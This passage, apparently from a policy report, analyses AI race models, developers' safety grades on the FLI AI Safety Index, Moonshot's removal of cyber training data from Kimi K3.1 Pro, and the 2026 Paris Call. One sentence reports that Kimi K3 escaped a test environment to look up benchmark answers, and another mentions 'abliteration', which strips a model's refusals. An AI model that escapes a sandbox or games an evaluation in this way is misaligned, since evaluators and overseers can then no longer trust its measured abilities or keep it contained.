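| Skill matters little, full enmity (µ = 1, e = 1) | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Skill matters a lot, half enmity (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| | Its own capability | 3% | 1.3% |
| | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

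In one case where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak.

The danger tends to increase when developers know how strong their rivals are, which is a problem for safety cooperation because shared evaluations give them that information. But a developer that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions without losing its lead, so the effect of publishing a particular test depends on what it reveals.

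In later models that spread the race over many rounds, developers that skip precautions tend to win short races, but in long ones accidents can cancel out the time they saved. In some versions, society does better when developers take more risks, because accidents are unlikely and the benefits come sooner.

Under the race model, allies' national models are less worrying than the jump from 50% to 80% suggests. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety depends only on its lead over the second team. More teams raise the risk because the top two are then likely to be closer together, so a team that is clearly far behind has no effect. A Swiss or South Korean model well behind the frontier therefore puts little pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI, and less than Moonshot, which was about three months behind in early December.

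Greater enmity can raise the risk even without a new competitor. With µ = 1 and two teams that know nothing, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50%. A cutoff that made allies more hostile to American developers could in theory make a race more dangerous, if the allies were serious contenders.

The model also assumes that the race has one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But any AI model that can break into a hospital's network puts the hospital in danger, whether or not its developer came first. The risk from this kind of misuse depends most on the least careful developer with a capable model.

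### How careful developers are now

The broadest current comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

The last column of the table shows who had signed the EU's Code of Practice when the European Commission published its first list of 26 signatories in August 2025.

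| Developer | Home | Score | Grade | Signed the EU Code by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | No |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | Safety chapter only |
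| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Yes |

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones 0.7, and Mistral has the lowest score of all. An ally that moved work from Claude to Mistral or Qwen would therefore be relying on a developer with weaker safety practices. But sharing a government has not given American developers a common standard. Anthropic and xAI are 2.0 points apart, almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

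The low scores partly reflect how little some companies disclosed. The four lowest-scoring companies are the four that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and two of its indicators record whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. It included Mistral partly to have a European company in the comparison. Developers with weaker models have less risk to manage, but the graders held every company to the same absolute standard.

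Even so, Mistral has not published a full safety framework, and the reviewers say its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

Mistral's last place also shows how little signing the Code can guarantee. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, so a developer of smaller models commits to little by signing it. Meta refused to sign and still came fourth. Signatories score higher on average, but signing is one of the 37 indicators.

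The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US directive, so the grades are a baseline and can't show any effect of the cutoff. They show that norms were already weakening. Four of the eight companies graded in the previous edition had dropped a grade and only Meta had risen. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds, and some made their caution depend on what competitors did. The race model predicts this behaviour, but these four companies are American and were competing mostly with each other and with Chinese developers.

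### The developers of national models

The index leaves out the developers of most national models, and nobody has audited them on a comparable scale. An earlier promise provides some evidence about developers in dependent states. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. They included Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), South Korea's Naver, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Canada's Cohere. Naver, G42 and Cohere had published frameworks by early 2025, but Mistral and Z.ai still had no full framework when the institute's reviewers checked in June 2026.

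Some developers outside the United States have adopted this norm, but governments choosing national developers may not reward it. South Korea dropped Naver from its national competition over a Chinese component, and a government that chooses developers by where their technology comes from may pass over one with better safety practices.

Many national models are also too small for the strictest rules. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. SK Telecom's consortium used at most 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training of A.X K1. If each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a typical working speed for that hardware, the total would be roughly 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold.

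The exemption is reasonable while such models are far behind, but that may soon change. If the computing power needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, then in about eleven months a consortium could use the same 4 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that needs 10²⁵ today. To keep covering equally dangerous models, regulators would have to lower the threshold regularly or judge models by what they can do.

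### A Chinese developer that held back

Moonshot is the best example of a safety norm holding without shared access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI both block customers in China, where Moonshot is based. Yet in October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the data and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

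For open-weight models, filtering the training data works better than teaching the model to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can remove refusals fairly cheaply, but they would need suitable data and computing power to train the model in a skill it never learned.

Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills were modest compared with the model's progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the same tasks. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, which means the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been a better hacking tool, while the released version is slightly worse. Moonshot in effect followed the incremental-risk standard that Anthropic had argued for in June.

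Moonshot may have had reasons other than wanting to follow good practice. About a week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Training a model takes long enough that Moonshot must have decided on the cuts before the proposal appeared, but reports that Beijing was considering export controls had circulated since July. That month, Constantin notes, the White House also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips covered by a US ban. In August, Kimi K3 was criticized for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

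Foreign evaluators may also have influenced it. A joint test by AISI and CAISI, which NIST published in July, had found that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak. If that finding helped persuade Moonshot, the norm reached China through a shared evaluation, without any exchange of model access. No public evidence shows which of these pressures mattered most.

One company's decision doesn't make a norm, and DeepSeek's higher score suggests that not all Chinese developers follow it. Other developers show signs of interest, though. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, was among the initial signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026, according to its list of *Individual Signatories*. But Z.ai has no safety framework, which makes this another case where practice hasn't matched a promise.

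### From the UN Dialogue to the Paris Call

Governments can also write norms together, and they tried twice in the five months after the directive. The UN General Assembly had created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 for all member states to discuss AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, days after the US government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. The meeting was planned to produce only a summary of the discussion, so it would not set a standard for developers.

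Chatham House warned beforehand that the Dialogue faced demands it could not reconcile. AI rules need the United States and its companies, but Washington preferred deals with chosen partners, and its sudden policy changes made cooperation harder. Chatham House also saw an opportunity for middle powers, which had a new reason to coordinate with one another. At a UN gathering that week, Secretary-General António Guterres said that people today may be "the last generation able to set the terms" for coexistence with machines, as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

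The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November, was smaller and more specific. Six governments and ten companies signed it on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

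The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Germany, Italy and South Korea are also missing from the Dutch government's list.

Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, a public repository of test results that are safe to publish, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is mainly a concern for open-weight models.

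The promises have no deadlines and set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as weak. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". An American company could probably keep that promise while letting US officials decide when foreign testers see a model. The strictest wording is "strict compliance", but it applies to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. If those authorities choose different standards, every developer could comply without following a common rule.

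The text of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differs slightly between countries' copies. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it.

In February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration in Paris in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

| | February 2025 declaration | November 2026 Paris Call |
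|---|---|---|
| Governments | 58 countries | 9 by 10 November |
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign |
| Main subject | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | Safety of the most capable models |

The cutoff can't have caused the American absence, because Washington had also stayed out sixteen months before it. Britain's change of position fits the idea that losing access pushes allies to write their own rules, since it signed about a month after the dispute over AISI's early access to American models. The British government also wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

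But the two texts are too different for the comparison to prove much. The summer's accidents in security tests explain the 2026 declaration at least as well as the cutoff does. The declaration doesn't mention the cutoff, though it does call for a "predictable" regulatory framework. Its promises about incident warnings and shutting down models during internal use are more obviously a response to the accidents.

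The participation of American companies also counts against the idea that the cutoff has already divided developers into national camps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined allied governments in signing a set of norms that the US government did not sign. Anthropic would have had strong reason not to sign if developers had split that way.

### Pacts among middle powers

Some allies are considering closer arrangements that would not need Washington. Reiners describes the EU and Canada as looking to band together to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a more ambitious proposal by AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several European and Canadian research centres, asks countries to pool computing power, data and talent. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented it in November 2025, seven months before the directive,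 so interest in such a project predates the cutoff. No group of middle powers has yet agreed to undertake one.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since that leaves fewer competitors. This advice may not work for allies, because five weak national projects barely affect the leaders in the race model, but one strong joint project might come close enough to make them cut precautions. However, governments that pay for a joint project can write testing and publication duties into its founding agreement. They would also have to agree on only one set of duties, whereas five national developers could end up with five different sets.

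### One government or several

There is a good case for keeping the most capable models in a few companies under one government. In June the Commerce Department got new safety commitments from Anthropic within eighteen days. No international body has ever done anything similar. A pause would also be easier with fewer developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing down or stopping, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time, on terms everyone can verify. Each additional country with a leading developer adds another party that has to agree.

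That argument holds only if the government wants a high standard and applies it to everyone. Washington has not brought xAI up to Anthropic's level. It keeps its framework for reviewing new models private, so outsiders could not easily tell if it lowered the requirements. A standard that only one government upholds disappears when that government changes its mind, as Britain found in September when a White House request threatened its early access to new models.

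Having more governments involved makes a safety norm more likely to survive if only one of them needs to uphold it, but less likely if all of them must. Suppose each government has a 30% chance of abandoning a norm within five years, independently of the others (the figures are invented). A norm that depends on one government then has a 70% chance of surviving. With three governments, the chance that at least one still upholds the norm is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, but the chance that all three do is only 0.7³, or about 34%. In practice governments influence each other, so the 97% is too optimistic.

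One determined government with a large market can be enough to sustain the norms of testing models and publishing risk frameworks. The EU's rules apply to American companies that sell in Europe, even though the United States has no equivalent law. If more governments set rules, these norms are more likely to survive a policy change by any one of them.

Withholding a dangerous skill works only if every capable developer does it. Moonshot's restraint could not stop people from using DeepSeek's stronger hacking model, which they had already downloaded. More developers would make this norm harder to maintain once their models were good enough to be dangerous. Most allied national models are not that capable, so for now the norm depends mainly on developers in the United States and China.
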